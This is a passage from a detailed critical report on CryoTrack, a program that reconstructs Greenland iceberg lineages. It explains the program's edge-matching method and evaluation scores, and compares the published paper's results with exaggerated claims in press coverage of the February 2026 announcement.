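Because of this tolerance, two nearly straight edges can match very well even if they come from unrelated icebergs, since their values hardly vary. A low warping distance is therefore only a reason to try fitting the child at that place.

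Each of the roughly 65,000 comparisons between two outlines needs a table of 100 cells, so the program must fill about 6.5 million cells before it moves the child.

### Placing the child on the parent

The program starts with the pair of stretches that has the lowest warping distance. It goes back to the map coordinates of the points in both stretches and looks for the rotation R and shift t that bring the child's points closest to the parent's. "Closest" means that this sum is as small as possible:

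|R(p₁) + t − q₁|² + |R(p₂) + t − q₂|² + … + |R(p₁₀) + t − q₁₀|²

Here p₁ to p₁₀ are the child's ten points and q₁ to q₁₀ are the parent's. The program then applies the same rotation and shift to the whole child to lay it over the parent.

Ten points cover only about 4 percent of an outline, so a small error in the angle has a large effect on the far side of the iceberg. If the angle is wrong by 2 degrees, a point 5 kilometres from the matched stretch is about 175 metres out of place. To correct this, the program uses a method called iterative closest point, this time with all the points on both outlines. It pairs points on one outline with the nearest points on the other, moves the child to reduce the gaps, and repeats with new pairs.

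CryoTrack then checks that more than 96 percent of the child's area lies inside the parent. The threshold is below 100 percent to allow for errors in the outlines. Evans and colleagues chose 96 percent by experiment.

If the child fails the test, the program discards that position and tries the pair of stretches with the next-lowest warping distance. It continues until a position passes or it has tried every pair with a distance below the median, which can take more than 30,000 attempts for a single parent and child. If none passes, the program does not link the two.

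The first position that passes is the one the program keeps for that parent, even if a later one would have fitted better. It then scores the fit by the typical gap between the two outlines, the root mean squared error:

error = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₖ²) / k)

The d's are the gaps between paired points, and k is the number of pairs. Gaps of 30, 40 and 50 metres, for example, give an error of about 41 metres. The score uses only inliers, which are pairs close enough to count as a match. Including every point would penalise a correct parent, because the child's newly broken sides lie far from the parent's old edge. But leaving out the poor matches means a wrong parent could also score well by closely matching a short stretch of the child's edge.

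Evans and colleagues suggest that this procedure could also track floes of sea ice or help to reassemble broken archaeological objects, provided that their edges have enough distinctive detail. It needs only the outlines of the pieces, whereas most programs for solving picture puzzles rely on the printed image.

### Fitting several pieces

When several new icebergs appear, the program starts with the largest. It tries to fit this piece into every possible parent and accepts the one with the smallest error. It records the link, then cuts the piece's area out of the parent's outline. The rest of the parent goes back on the list of possible parents, and the program moves on to the next piece.

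Cutting each matched piece out of the parent prevents another piece from being matched to the same part. It also creates a new edge along the line of the break. The first piece can be recognised only by the parent's old edge, but a neighbouring piece may fit the new edge too.

In this invented example, the process can match two children correctly but miss a third. An iceberg, P, with an area of 60 square kilometres, disappears, and three new icebergs, A, B and C, appear nearby soon afterwards. Their areas are 30, 18 and 4 square kilometres. The remaining 8 square kilometres of P have melted or broken into fragments too small to detect. Another iceberg, Q, with an area of 45 square kilometres, has also disappeared close by.

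The program begins with A, the largest piece. Both P and Q pass the drift filter, and A fits inside either of them, but the error is 60 metres for P and 190 metres for Q, so the program chooses P. Of A's 30 square kilometres, 29.5 lie inside P, or about 98 percent. The program cuts this area out of P, leaving 30.5 square kilometres.

Next, B fits best into the remainder of P, with 17.6 of its 18 square kilometres inside, again about 98 percent. The program cuts out this area, leaving 12.9 square kilometres.

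B is slightly out of position and covers part of the place where C belongs. Although the remainder is more than three times C's size, the best position the program can find puts only 3.7 of C's 4 square kilometres (92.5 percent) inside it, so the program rejects the fit. C does not fit what is left of any other iceberg either, so the program records it as the start of a new lineage.

| Piece | Area (km²) | Area inside the parent (km²) | Share inside | Result |
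|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 29.5 | 98.3% | Child of P |
| B | 18 | 17.6 | 97.8% | Child of P |
| C | 4 | 3.7 | 92.5% | No parent found |

If C later breaks up, the program may link its pieces to C correctly, but the missed link prevents it from tracing them back any further. In this example, the record still connects 48 of the 52 square kilometres of surviving ice to P, because C is the smallest piece.

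Something similar happened in the test on the CI2D3 Database, where the program correctly matched three children of a large iceberg but missed a fourth. Evans and colleagues call the method "greedy", a computing term meaning that it makes the best available choice at each step and never revises it. In the invented example, moving B slightly would have made room for C, but the program had already fixed B's position.

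Matching large pieces first limits the damage from wrong matches. Their long edges have more detail to match, so it makes sense to place them while the parent's outline is still complete. However, a mistake with a large piece is more serious because it removes a large area from the wrong parent, leaving less room for that iceberg's real children.

### The five settings

The user can adjust five settings in this part of the program. Evans and colleagues tried various combinations and used these values in their test:

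| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Sigma | 5,000 metres | How far an iceberg's drift may differ from the typical drift |
| Probability threshold | 0.05 | How likely a position must be for an iceberg there to count as a possible parent |
| Proportional overlap | 0.96 | How much of the child must lie inside the parent |
| Time buffer | 6 time steps | How long before the child's appearance the parent may have been last seen |
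| Sub-section length | 10 points | How long the compared stretches of edge are |

Sigma and the probability threshold together determine the size of the search area. According to the paper, a larger area increases precision and decreases recall, but the two terms are probably reversed. A larger area includes more possible parents, so the program should find more of the true ones (higher recall) but also accept more false ones (lower precision), as it does with a wider search radius for tracklets.

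Lowering the required overlap makes both precision and recall worse because the program accepts more poor fits. Each one cuts the wrong shape out of the parent, so smaller pieces no longer fit what remains.

Lengthening or shortening the time buffer tended to reduce precision. Stretches of more than ten points took longer to compare and worked less well for small icebergs, while shorter ones contained too little information. The paper attributes the difficulty with small icebergs to their having fewer points, which is puzzling because CryoTrack gives every outline 256 points. The lack of detail in small outlines may be a better explanation.

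None of the settings caused a sudden change in the results, which suggests that the program does not depend on one exact combination of values, at least for the Greenland icebergs in the test.

### When an iceberg gets a new number

After fitting the pieces, CryoTrack gives each iceberg an identity number and records the number of its parent. An iceberg keeps its number until the program detects a breakup, meaning that two or more icebergs have the same parent. Each child then gets a new number. A parent can have any number of children, but a child can have only one parent.

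An iceberg can lose half its area and keep its number if the program finds no pieces that fit the missing part. In the example above, if the program had matched A to P but missed B and C, A would have kept P's number, because a single child does not count as a breakup. But an iceberg that loses only a small corner gets a new number if the program finds the corner and links it to the old outline.

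When A-68D broke off A-68A, the U.S. National Ice Center kept the name A-68A for the main body, whereas CryoTrack would have given both pieces new numbers and recorded A-68A as their parent. To follow the main body through several breakups, a CryoTrack user has to pick out the largest child each time, as Evans and colleagues do in a diagram of iceberg 1167 from the CI2D3 Database. The number of generations in a lineage is therefore a poor measure of how badly an iceberg has broken up, since losing ten small corners one after another can produce ten generations and collapsing into fifty pieces at once produces only one.

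Touching icebergs can cause a more serious error if a detector outlines them as one for more than six time steps, because the program then treats their later separation as a breakup. The program accepts only parents larger than the child, so neither original iceberg can be the parent of the combined outline. Both lineages therefore end when the icebergs touch, and after they separate, the program can trace them back only to the combined outline. If one came from Petermann Glacier and the other from a glacier farther north, the record would wrongly give them the same origin.

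## How well CryoTrack did on Greenland icebergs

CryoTrack follows intact icebergs well but is much weaker at identifying the parent iceberg that a fragment broke off from. In the test on the CI2D3 Database, it found only about a third of the parent-child links that the Canadian experts had recorded, and most of the parent links it proposed were wrong. It still traced 94 percent of the icebergs' total area to the right source, because a few large icebergs hold most of the ice and it rarely loses track of them.

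### The test and its scores

The team gave CryoTrack the experts' outlines from the waters around Petermann Glacier and Nares Strait, then compared its links with the experts' own. They scored the links with traccuracy, a free program for evaluating cell trackers, which they adapted to read outlines on a map.

Evans and colleagues expected the most trouble in the fjord in front of the glacier, where icebergs crowd together and new ones keep appearing, so they repeated the test without any outlines that touched the fjord. They had to make one correction by hand, for an iceberg that had left the fjord, drifted back in and broken up there before its pieces were next seen outside. They changed the iceberg's identity number so that they could still score the lineage of its pieces.

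All the scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect:

| Measure | What it measures | Whole area | Without the fjord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking accuracy | How little correction CryoTrack's record needs to match the experts' | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Target effectiveness | Average share of an expert path that the best-matching CryoTrack path covers | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Track purity | Average share of a CryoTrack path that the best-matching expert path covers | 0.87 | 0.88 |
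| Root precision | Share of icebergs traced to the right source | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Root area precision | The same share, with each iceberg weighted by its area | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Division precision | Share of proposed parent links that are right | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Division recall | Share of the experts' parent links that CryoTrack found | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Division F1 score | Harmonic mean of division precision and recall | 0.37 | 0.46 |

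(The paper's text gives division precision for the whole area as 0.39. A value of about 0.385, rounded in two ways, would explain the difference.)

Target effectiveness and track purity reflect different mistakes. Suppose the experts followed an iceberg for ten steps. CryoTrack follows it for seven, loses it for one, and then follows it for the last two as a new iceberg. Its longer path covers seven of the ten steps, so the target effectiveness is 0.7. Both paths contain only this iceberg, so their purity is 1. If CryoTrack had instead jumped from one iceberg to another halfway along a path, the purity would have been lower.

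In the test, effectiveness was lower than purity, which suggests that CryoTrack more often cuts an iceberg's path short than mixes up two icebergs. The six-step limit on gaps in a tracklet is a likely reason.

### Why 0.98 flatters the tool

Tracking accuracy is the highest score in the table and the least informative. It comes from cell biology. Matula, Maška and colleagues (2015), in *Cell Tracking Accuracy Measurement Based on Comparison of Acyclic Oriented Graphs*, treat a tracking record as a diagram, with a dot for each cell in each image and lines that join the dots over time. They count the corrections that would turn a program's diagram into the experts' diagram. Each correction has a cost, which reflects how much work it would take to make by hand:

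| Correction | Cost |
|---|---|
| Add a missed object | 10 |
| Split objects that the program detected as one | 5 |
| Remove a false object | 1 |
| Add a missing link | 1.5 |
| Remove a wrong link | 1 |
| Change the type of a link | 1 |

*Scale Selection and Machine Learning-based Cell Segmentation and Tracking* gives the formula that turns the total cost into a score:

tracking accuracy = 1 − (cost of the corrections / cost of building the whole record from nothing)

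If the corrections would cost more than starting afresh, the score is 0.

Most of the possible penalty is for missed objects, and CryoTrack could not miss any because the team gave it the same outlines they used for scoring. For a record of 1,000 outlines, nearly all linked to an earlier one, a program that produced nothing would incur a penalty of about 10,000 for the missing outlines and 1,500 for the missing links. A program that received the outlines but made no links would incur only the 1,500, so it would score 1 − 1,500/11,500, or 0.87.

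If the team kept the standard penalties, a tracker that made no links at all would score 0.87 on this scale. A score of 0.98 corresponds to a total penalty of about 230, equivalent to some 150 missing links. If all the errors were missing links, CryoTrack would have missed about 15 percent of the links. That is a respectable result, but calling it "98 percent accurate" would be misleading.

Matula and colleagues designed the measure to compare programs working on the same images, and where the scale starts doesn't matter for that purpose. Evans and colleagues call the score "artificially elevated" because detection was perfect. They report it as a benchmark for later studies, in which a program rather than a person might draw the outlines.

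The published abstract mistakenly gives the overall tracking accuracy as "0.98 %", which would mean that almost everything was wrong. The revised manuscript that Evans and colleagues submitted after review has 0.98 without a percent sign, so the sign was added later.

### Half the icebergs, most of the ice

The team devised two measures for this study, root precision and root area precision, that relate more directly to where a glacier's ice ends up. CryoTrack follows each iceberg's links back to the original iceberg, or root. The result is correct if the experts' links lead to the same root. An iceberg that came straight off the glacier is its own root, because the database has no outline of the glacier front.

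By this test CryoTrack found the right source for 51 percent of the icebergs, but those icebergs made up 94 percent of the area. A simple example shows how both can be true. Suppose there are ten icebergs, one of 100 square kilometres and nine of 1 square kilometre each. CryoTrack traces the large one correctly and four of the small ones:

root precision = 5 / 10 = 0.50

root area precision = (100 + 4) / (100 + 9) = 0.95

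If CryoTrack had traced all nine small icebergs but lost the large one, its root precision would have been 0.90 and its root area precision 0.08.

Weighting by area makes sense for calculating how much fresh water a glacier sends to a distant sea. Evans and colleagues expect the share of the volume to be higher than 94 percent, because larger icebergs tend to be thicker, but they had no thickness measurements to check this.

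The 94 percent may count some ice more than once, so it may differ from the share of surviving ice that CryoTrack traced correctly. The team scored each iceberg at its last sighting, which for a parent comes just before it breaks, so parents seem to count as well as their pieces. For example, if CryoTrack correctly traced an iceberg of 100 square kilometres but could not trace the two halves it split into, the score would be 100 out of 200, or 0.50, even though CryoTrack had lost track of all the ice still afloat. The paper does not report a score for the final pieces alone.

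### Large icebergs and small ones

The team also calculated root precision by size, with classes based on a scheme that Wesche and Dierking proposed in 2015. Each class covers icebergs up to ten times as large as the one before:

| Class | Area (km²) | How well CryoTrack traced the source |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Less than 0.1 | Worst of the five classes |
| A1 | 0.1 to 1 | Moderately well |
| A2 | 1 to 10 | Moderately well |
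| A3 | 10 to 100 | Correct for the vast majority |
| A4 | 100 to 1,000 | Correct for the vast majority |

Evans and colleagues attribute the decline to small icebergs' shorter edges, which have less room for distinctive features, and to their greater numbers, which give each one more lookalikes. The radar images are also too coarse to show much of the smallest icebergs' shapes.

One referee asked for the smallest iceberg that CryoTrack can reliably trace. In *Response to Anonymous Reviewer #1*, which answers both referees, the team added the areas of the classes to the paper but did not name a minimum. From their description, 10 square kilometres is the safest figure to use.

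Most icebergs are smaller than that. Crawford and colleagues found that when the number of icebergs from the 2010 Petermann calving peaked in early 2011, most were smaller than 1 square kilometre. Such pieces hold little of the ice, but the wind can carry them far from their parent. Nearly all the strips that snap off the edges of tabular icebergs in Huth, Adcroft and Sergienko's ocean model would belong to class A1. CryoTrack is therefore weakest on the pieces whose paths are hardest to guess from their parent's.

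### Following an iceberg over days and weeks

A ship's captain needs to know where an iceberg has been recently and which way it is heading, but has little use for knowing what it broke off from. To test CryoTrack for this purpose, the team measured how well it could keep identifying the same iceberg over different numbers of time intervals.

Over one interval, precision was 0.97, recall was 0.90 and the F1 score was 0.93. The F1 score stayed above 0.90 for up to five intervals and above 0.75 for up to 30 intervals. These scores measure how well CryoTrack recognises an iceberg. It does not forecast where one will go.

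The scores fall more slowly than one would expect if every iceberg were equally hard to follow. If each link had an independent 93 percent chance of being right, only 70 percent of paths would still be correct after five intervals and 11 percent after 30. So CryoTrack probably makes most of its errors on a minority of difficult icebergs and follows most of the others for long periods without a mistake. A map in the paper shows a small iceberg whose long path is missing only one link, and a very small one that CryoTrack repeatedly loses and links to the wrong outlines. The score for 30 intervals may also cover easier icebergs, since it can include only those that last that long.

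The length of an interval is less clear. Evans and colleagues equate five intervals with about two months and 30 with about a year by counting each interval as two weeks. But two weeks was the CI2D3 team's upper limit, and the real gaps were often much shorter.

CryoTrack's own time steps, from one of the 706 dates to the next, average only about three days. Even that is slightly too long, because Crawford and colleagues list no monitoring between July 2009 and August 2010. Without that gap the average is about 2.3 days. If the intervals in the test are these time steps, as the paper's wording suggests, the conversion comes out very differently:

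| Number of intervals | At two weeks each | At 2.3 to 3 days each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 weeks | About 2 weeks |
| 30 | 60 weeks | About 10 to 13 weeks |

Before publication, a referee asked whether the intervals corresponded to real time and, if so, whether the graph could show hours or days. The team answered that the time steps are irregular and that "it doesn't, therefore, make sense in this context to convert to physical time intervals". They changed the caption to say that the intervals are not uniform, but left the conversion to two months and a year in the text.

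The safer reading is that CryoTrack keeps an F1 score above 0.90 for about two weeks and above 0.75 for about three months. That would still be useful at sea, where decisions concern the next days or weeks. These scores are not enough to claim that the program can reliably follow individual icebergs for a year.

### Finding the parents

The division scores test the part of CryoTrack that is new, the matching of pieces to the icebergs they broke from. They are also the lowest scores. Precision and recall can be turned into numbers of links:

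| For every 100 parent links recorded by the experts | Whole area | Without the fjord |
|---|---|---|
| Links CryoTrack found | 35 | 34 |
| Links it missed | 65 | 66 |
| Wrong links it added | About 57 | About 15 |

CryoTrack sometimes classified a link as a breakup where the experts saw the same iceberg drifting on, or the reverse. The team scored these links leniently, counting them as correct if they joined the right two outlines.

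This rule helps to explain how CryoTrack can miss two thirds of the parent links and still trace most of the ice. Suppose an iceberg of 100 square kilometres loses four pieces of 1 square kilometre each. The experts record the four pieces and the remaining main body of 96 square kilometres as five children. CryoTrack fails to link any of the four pieces to the parent, so it keeps tracking the main body as the same iceberg. It has found one link out of five, a recall of 0.20, but has traced 96 percent of the ice to its source.

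CryoTrack can also assign a piece to the wrong parent and still trace it to the right source. The 2010 Petermann iceberg, for example, split into PII-A and PII-B. If CryoTrack mistakenly assigned a piece of PII-B to PII-A, its lineage would still lead back to the 2010 iceberg. Root precision can therefore be higher than the division scores.

Evans and colleagues show the range of results with four reconstructed breakups. CryoTrack placed every piece correctly for one medium-sized parent iceberg and one small one. For a large parent, it placed three pieces and missed a fourth. In the worst case, it made one correct link and four wrong ones, and missed four others, so precision and recall were both 0.20. They use this example to explain the two most common ways the matching fails.

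### Small pieces of a large parent

Matching is difficult when every piece is much smaller than the parent and most of the parent's ice has melted or broken into fragments too small to detect. Little of the parent's original edge then survives, and only in short stretches.

Giving every outline 256 points makes this worse. Consider a square parent of 100 square kilometres and a square child of 1 square kilometre:

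| | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the edge | 40 km | 4 km |
| Distance between points | 156 m | 16 m |
| Length of a ten-point stretch | 1.4 km | 140 m |

In this example CryoTrack compares 140 metres of the child's edge with 1.4 kilometres of the other iceberg's, so the two stretches cannot show the same piece of edge even where the icebergs share one. The child's stretch is also barely longer than one cell of a typical radar image. For a child of 50 square kilometres, the stretch would be 1 kilometre long, which is close enough to 1.4 kilometres for the comparison to work.

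The later check that 96 percent of the child lies inside the parent does little to prevent wrong matches. It is strict for a piece half the parent's size, but a piece one hundredth the parent's size can pass in many wrong places, including inside an iceberg it did not break from.

### New icebergs near the glacier

The other common failure occurs near the front of Petermann Glacier, where a new iceberg has often broken off the glacier itself, but CryoTrack can only choose another iceberg as its parent. The CI2D3 team had not outlined the glacier front, and Evans and colleagues could not do so without the radar images.

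Many small icebergs can appear near the front at almost the same time. If one of them fits by chance inside an iceberg already floating in the fjord, CryoTrack accepts the match because it has no better explanation to compare it with. The match also takes up area in the parent iceberg that its real fragments should fill. The breakup with four wrong links and four missed ones happened near the front.

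A similar problem occurs at the edges of the study area. Icebergs from glaciers farther north drift in, and CryoTrack may wrongly label them as fragments of a nearby iceberg. When an iceberg drifts out, its tracklet ends, so it looks like a parent that has broken up.

With the fjord excluded, the number of wrong links for every 100 true ones fell from about 57 to 15, and division precision rose from 0.38 to 0.70, but recall did not improve. Confusion near the glacier therefore accounts for most of the wrong links but does not explain why CryoTrack misses so many true ones. The team suggests letting CryoTrack choose the glacier as a parent. This should make its proposed links more reliable, but on this evidence it would still miss about two thirds of the true links.

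The scores without the fjord also don't show how CryoTrack would perform in ordinary use. Removing the fjord cuts off the early part of many lineages, which leaves fewer links to get wrong on the way back to the source. Tracing ice to a particular glacier requires including the water in front of it.

### The referees' objections

One of the two referees commented on the preprint by Evans and colleagues on 8 August 2025 that the division scores "look pretty low", even without the fjord, and asked for examples of failures and a full discussion of the reasons. The close-up examples in the first version had shown only successful matches.

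The team replied eleven days later. They did not dispute the scores, but added two of the four breakups described above, including the worst one, and the explanation of the two common failures. This answered the request, though they did not say how many of the errors each failure causes. The test without the fjord gives a rough estimate for wrong links, but there is no estimate for missed links.

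In the paper, the team describes the result as good "given its novelty". This is hard to judge because no earlier program linked icebergs across breakups. The paper also includes no comparison with a simple rule, such as always choosing the nearest larger iceberg that has just disappeared or shrunk, so it is unclear how much matching edges improves on using distance and size alone.

The other referee asked whether the experts' links carried "severe uncertainties" because parents were chosen by eye. The team agreed that there was uncertainty but answered that human judgement is currently the only workable way to produce such links for so many icebergs. Some correct answers could also be marked wrong. If CryoTrack found an orphan's true parent, for example, the link would count as an error because the experts had recorded no parent, and nobody knows how often this happened.

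The same referee asked how uncertainties in the matching would affect the results. Evans and colleagues replied that this depends on how people use the lineages, and did not pursue it further. One likely use is counting how many pieces icebergs break into, and the scores allow a check of this. For every 100 true links in the whole area, CryoTrack proposed about 92, so the total would look nearly right even though most of the proposed links were wrong. Outside the fjord, its links were much more reliable, but it proposed only about 49 for every 100 true ones, so a modeller who counted them would conclude that icebergs produce about half as many pieces as the experts recorded.

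## The February 2026 announcement compared with the paper

AFP and at least five other outlets covered the 5 February 2026 announcement without giving any of these scores. They described a broader tool than the paper does, one that finds icebergs in satellite images, names them when they form and traces every piece to its origin.

The outlets mostly paraphrased BAS, so the exact wording of its announcement is uncertain apart from Ben Evans's statement and a few short phrases. A point that several outlets make in nearly the same words probably came from BAS, while a claim that appears in only one may be the reporter's own.

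### From manuscript to announcement

The work was not new to specialists by then. Evans, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *Icebergs, Genealogy and Jigsaw Puzzles*, had introduced it in an abstract for that year's meeting of the European Geosciences Union. The paper itself spent five months waiting between acceptance and publication:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 17 June 2025 | The team submits the paper to *The Cryosphere* |
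| 7 July 2025 | The journal opens the preprint to public comment |
| 21 August 2025 | The team submits a revised version |
| 22 August 2025 | The journal accepts it |
| 21 January 2026 | The journal publishes it |
| 5 February 2026 | BAS announces the tool |

Evans, Andrew Fleming and Scott Hosking, three of the five authors, work at BAS in Cambridge. Hosking also belongs to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and the paper lists Alan Lowe there too. Anna Crawford is at the University of Stirling. Fleming and Hosking conceived the project, and Evans developed the method and the code.

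*AI Tracks the Life Cycle of Icebergs* (Kubny, 2026) lists three funders: the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which is a British public funding body, the Turing Institute, and a BAS programme called Polar Science for a Sustainable Planet. Two of these funders also employed authors. That is normal for research of this kind, but it makes the journal's two anonymous referees the main outside check on the claims.

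### Finding icebergs and naming them

AFP reported that the tool "automatically identifies and names individual icebergs at birth". *New AI tool creates iceberg “family tree” from fragmented ice puzzle pieces*, an article on theweather.net, says that it uses satellite images to "locate and label" them. heise online's *Climate Research* also says that the AI analyses the satellite images. The agreement between these reports suggests that BAS described the tool this way.

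CryoTrack works from iceberg outlines and cannot interpret satellite images. In the published test, people had drawn every outline by hand. CryoTrack only recognises icebergs that have been seen before, but "identify" can also mean spotting an iceberg, which may explain the confusion.

*Response to Anonymous Reviewer #1* records that a referee wanted the abstract to state that the method does not tackle detection, because detection is still difficult and its errors affect the tracking. More than five months before the announcement, the team added a sentence to the abstract saying that the system deals with tracking but "not the related and challenging problem of their detection".

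The looser description can be defended as a summary of BAS's iceberg work as a whole. BAS does have a program that finds icebergs in radar images, the detector it announced in 2023, and British Antarctic Survey's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Lab* lists a wider project to detect icebergs, sea ice and wildlife from space. But the detector was tested on the sea off Thwaites Glacier in 2019 and 2020, and CryoTrack on northwest Greenland from 2008 to 2013, so neither paper shows how the two would work together. Evans and colleagues leave that to future work. They expect to have to adjust how much CryoTrack smooths each outline, and how long a stretch of edge it compares, before it can handle outlines drawn by a machine.

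The "names" the tool gives icebergs are numbers, such as 1167 for one iceberg in the paper. Oman News Agency's *AI Deployed to Monitor Iceberg Drift and Bolster Maritime Safety* (2026) describes the tool as providing "nomenclature", which sounds like an official register. Two other reports use phrases closer to the paper's numbering. Kubny has "unique identifiers", and El.kz's *AI tracks icebergs from birth to breakup to expose hidden climate effects* (2026), a Kazakh news site's version of a story from the website Interesting Engineering, has "unique identities".

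The number CryoTrack gives a piece of ice changes with every breakup the program detects. Running the program again with different settings could probably give the same piece a different number, so these numbers can't replace names like A-68A.

"At birth" is the least accurate part of AFP's phrase. CryoTrack had no outline of the glacier front, so it could not record a calving. It numbers an iceberg when its outline first appears, which may be long after it calved. This is hardly the reporters' fault, because the paper's abstract describes reconstructing paths "from calving to their eventual disintegration". The abstract does not mention the missing glacier front, or that the program takes no account of icebergs that drift out of the study area.

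### Trained, tested or tuned

The theweather.net article also describes the system as "trained on real observations" of icebergs from Petermann Glacier and other parts of northwest Greenland. AFP, heise online and El.kz wrote about tests instead, so "trained" may be the website's own wording. CryoTrack had no labelled training examples, and Evans and colleagues call their method "fully unsupervised".

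"Tested" is also incomplete, because the team had chosen the program's settings using the same outlines. CryoTrack also derives its map of iceberg shapes and the typical drift from those outlines, and the paper's appendix describes the drift as "learned" from the tracklets. This is learning only in a weak sense, because neither calculation uses the experts' links. The most accurate description is that the team tuned CryoTrack on Greenland icebergs and then scored it on the same ones.

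Oman News Agency reported that the system had been validated, and the paper's abstract calls the approach "comprehensively validated". The evaluation was broad, with scores for paths, sources, parent links and different lengths of time. But the word "validated" needs care because the paper has no results on data that played no part in choosing the settings, which people who build such programs usually want to see.

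Both referees brought up other regions. One suggested a new dataset by Guan and colleagues, on how Antarctic icebergs break up, as a possible future test. The other thought the method would probably work elsewhere but wanted the paper to state clearly that nobody had tried it. The team added that statement near the end of the discussion. They also narrowed a claim about tracing ice to particular glaciers, which now applies only where glaciers calve large icebergs. Many Greenland glaciers frequently shed small ones instead, and the referee expected the program to have trouble tracking those. The team agreed but replied that such icebergs rarely last long enough to carry much fresh water far from the fjord.

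### "Where each fragment came from"

Evans made the boldest claim: "For the first time, we can see where each fragment came from". Kubny's version replaced "each fragment" with "every single ice fragment". El.kz reported that the system could "consistently" track how the icebergs split, drifted and melted.

Evans's "each" is wrong on the published evidence. CryoTrack found about a third of the parent-child links in the experts' record. It traced only about half of the icebergs to the right source, but 94 percent of their total area. The statement would have been close to the truth if Evans had spoken of ice instead of fragments, and more useful to anyone interested in fresh water.

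The paper's abstract reports only two results, both high, which are the tracking accuracy of 0.98 (misprinted as a percentage) and the 94 percent. It omits the scores for parent links and the share of icebergs traced correctly. A journalist who read only the abstract would have missed the weakness in linking generations, which Evans and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper. They describe this linking as "weaker than for other aspects" and show a breakup that the tool tracked badly.

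Evans also said that the tool "finally gives us the observations we've been missing". The test produced no new observations of icebergs. It used outlines that Crawford and colleagues had published in 2018, the latest from December 2013. CryoTrack offers a way to turn outlines into lineages with much less labour, so Evans's statement makes better sense as a description of what BAS hopes to get from the tool. So does AFP's phrase "decades-long journey", because the test data cover less than six years.

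One error, apparently a simple misunderstanding, is heise online's statement that researchers can now watch icebergs melt, break apart "and even reassemble". The program reassembles them only on a computer, by fitting the outlines of the pieces back together.

### First in what respect

AFP called CryoTrack a "world-first AI tool to catalogue and track icebergs as they break apart". Theweather.net went further and wrongly announced the first iceberg family tree. The Canadian team behind the CI2D3 Database had already built family trees by hand, and the researchers needed those trees to check CryoTrack's results.

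The new family trees were also no bigger than earlier ones. CryoTrack's test used only part of the Canadian database, although AFP reported that family trees like these were "never before possible at this scale". An automatic method could in principle cover far more icebergs than people can, but the team has not yet done so.

CryoTrack was not the first automatic iceberg tracker either. Barbat and colleagues published one in 2021, and Koo and colleagues published another in 2023. In the preprint, the team still called its approach to tracking icebergs the first "comprehensively validated, scalable" one. After the second referee objected that it was "probably not the first approach overall", the team added the word "multi-generational". The claim in the abstract now covers only programs that follow icebergs from parent to child, so it is nearly the same as the next claim, that CryoTrack is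 the first program that can reconstruct lineages through breakups.

Evans and colleagues did not carry the correction through the rest of the paper. The published introduction still describes CryoTrack as the "first comprehensively evaluated, automatable, and scalable iceberg-tracking methodology of which we are ..." and does not mention generations. They can defend most of that description, because they found no thorough evaluation in the earlier work. "Scalable" is harder to defend because they kept their study area small to avoid long gaps between observations, and they write that larger areas will require a better way of handling time.

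The tool is still a first. No earlier program that the team or the referees mention could work out which larger iceberg a newly seen one had broken from, a problem Barbat had left open. AFP's phrase "as they break apart" correctly identifies what is new. The tool finds a third of the links, but it is worth more than that score suggests because the team has published the code and other researchers can now try to beat it on the same data.

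### The climate predictions

BAS told reporters that the system provides "vital new information", and AFP, also citing BAS, added that it "improves predictions about the future climate". The paper contains no climate predictions, and Evans and colleagues did not run an ocean or climate model. They write that a better understanding of how icebergs drift and break up will reduce the uncertainty in climate simulations, and they plan to apply the tracker to a whole continent to support future models of fresh water and calving.

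Several outlets named one model in particular, NEMO, the ocean component of the UK Earth System Model. They disagreed about whether it already uses the data:

| Source | Wording about the data |
|---|---|
| *New AI tool creates iceberg “family tree” from fragmented ice puzzle pieces* | "can be incorporated" into climate predictions, including NEMO |
| heise online | "can then be used" to improve models such as NEMO |
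| El.kz, 6 February | "will be incorporated" into NEMO |
| Kubny, 9 February | "are incorporated" into NEMO |

Only the first two fit the paper. The difference probably arose by accident in rewriting, but a reader of Kubny's article would conclude that British climate forecasts already depend on CryoTrack. AFP and Oman News Agency were more careful about shipping, and both said the tool could be adapted for it.

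El.kz also reported that the data "can be fed directly" into ocean and climate models. NEMO cannot use a lineage directly, because its icebergs melt but never break up. Modellers would first have to use many lineages to measure how often icebergs of different sizes break up and how large the pieces are. They would then have to write a rule for breakup, add it to the model, and check whether the simulated icebergs and meltwater matched satellite and ship observations more closely.

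CryoTrack does not provide enough information even to locate the meltwater, although heise online reported that the system can show where it is. CryoTrack records an iceberg's outline and position on each date. If the outline shrinks, the ice may have melted there, or it may have broken into pieces too small to detect that drifted away before melting.

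## What use in Antarctica and for shipping would require

As of early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published results from running CryoTrack on Antarctic icebergs, or on machine-drawn outlines from anywhere. In late September, the journal's web page for the paper by Evans and colleagues listed a study of how to simulate icebergs that run aground among their related work, but nothing further on CryoTrack. BAS may have unpublished results. According to the paper, the team intends to try machine-drawn outlines, then evaluate the program in Antarctica, and then run it around the whole continent.

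### Outlines from a detector

CryoTrack needs outlines of the icebergs in the same waters every few days or weeks. Researchers now have outlines of tens of thousands of Antarctic icebergs, but not at such short intervals.

*A six-year circum-Antarctic icebergs dataset (2018–2023)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) maps icebergs larger than 0.04 square kilometres south of 55° S. A program picked out the icebergs on Sentinel-1 radar images, and people corrected the outlines by hand. The count rose from 34,825 in 2018 to about 51,420 in 2021. The team used only images from October, when icebergs stand out best from the sea ice. They took 5 kilometres a day as a typical speed. At that speed, an iceberg could travel 1,800 kilometres before the next October, far beyond CryoTrack's search radius of 100 kilometres.

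To measure their errors, Chen and colleagues outlined the icebergs in four sample areas again by hand, on sharper images. They had missed 614 of about 5,800 icebergs. They also found 39 merged icebergs and 52 inaccurate outlines. The missed icebergs were small, so the total area was only about 2 percent too low. That is accurate enough to measure how much ice is afloat, but each missed iceberg leaves a gap in a lineage. A detector working without human correction would probably make more mistakes.

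Each October map also combines images from different days, so a drifting iceberg can appear on it twice. Chen and colleagues found 1,757 possible duplicates in 2021, about 3 percent of the total. CryoTrack would probably treat a duplicate as a new iceberg and look for the iceberg it broke off from.

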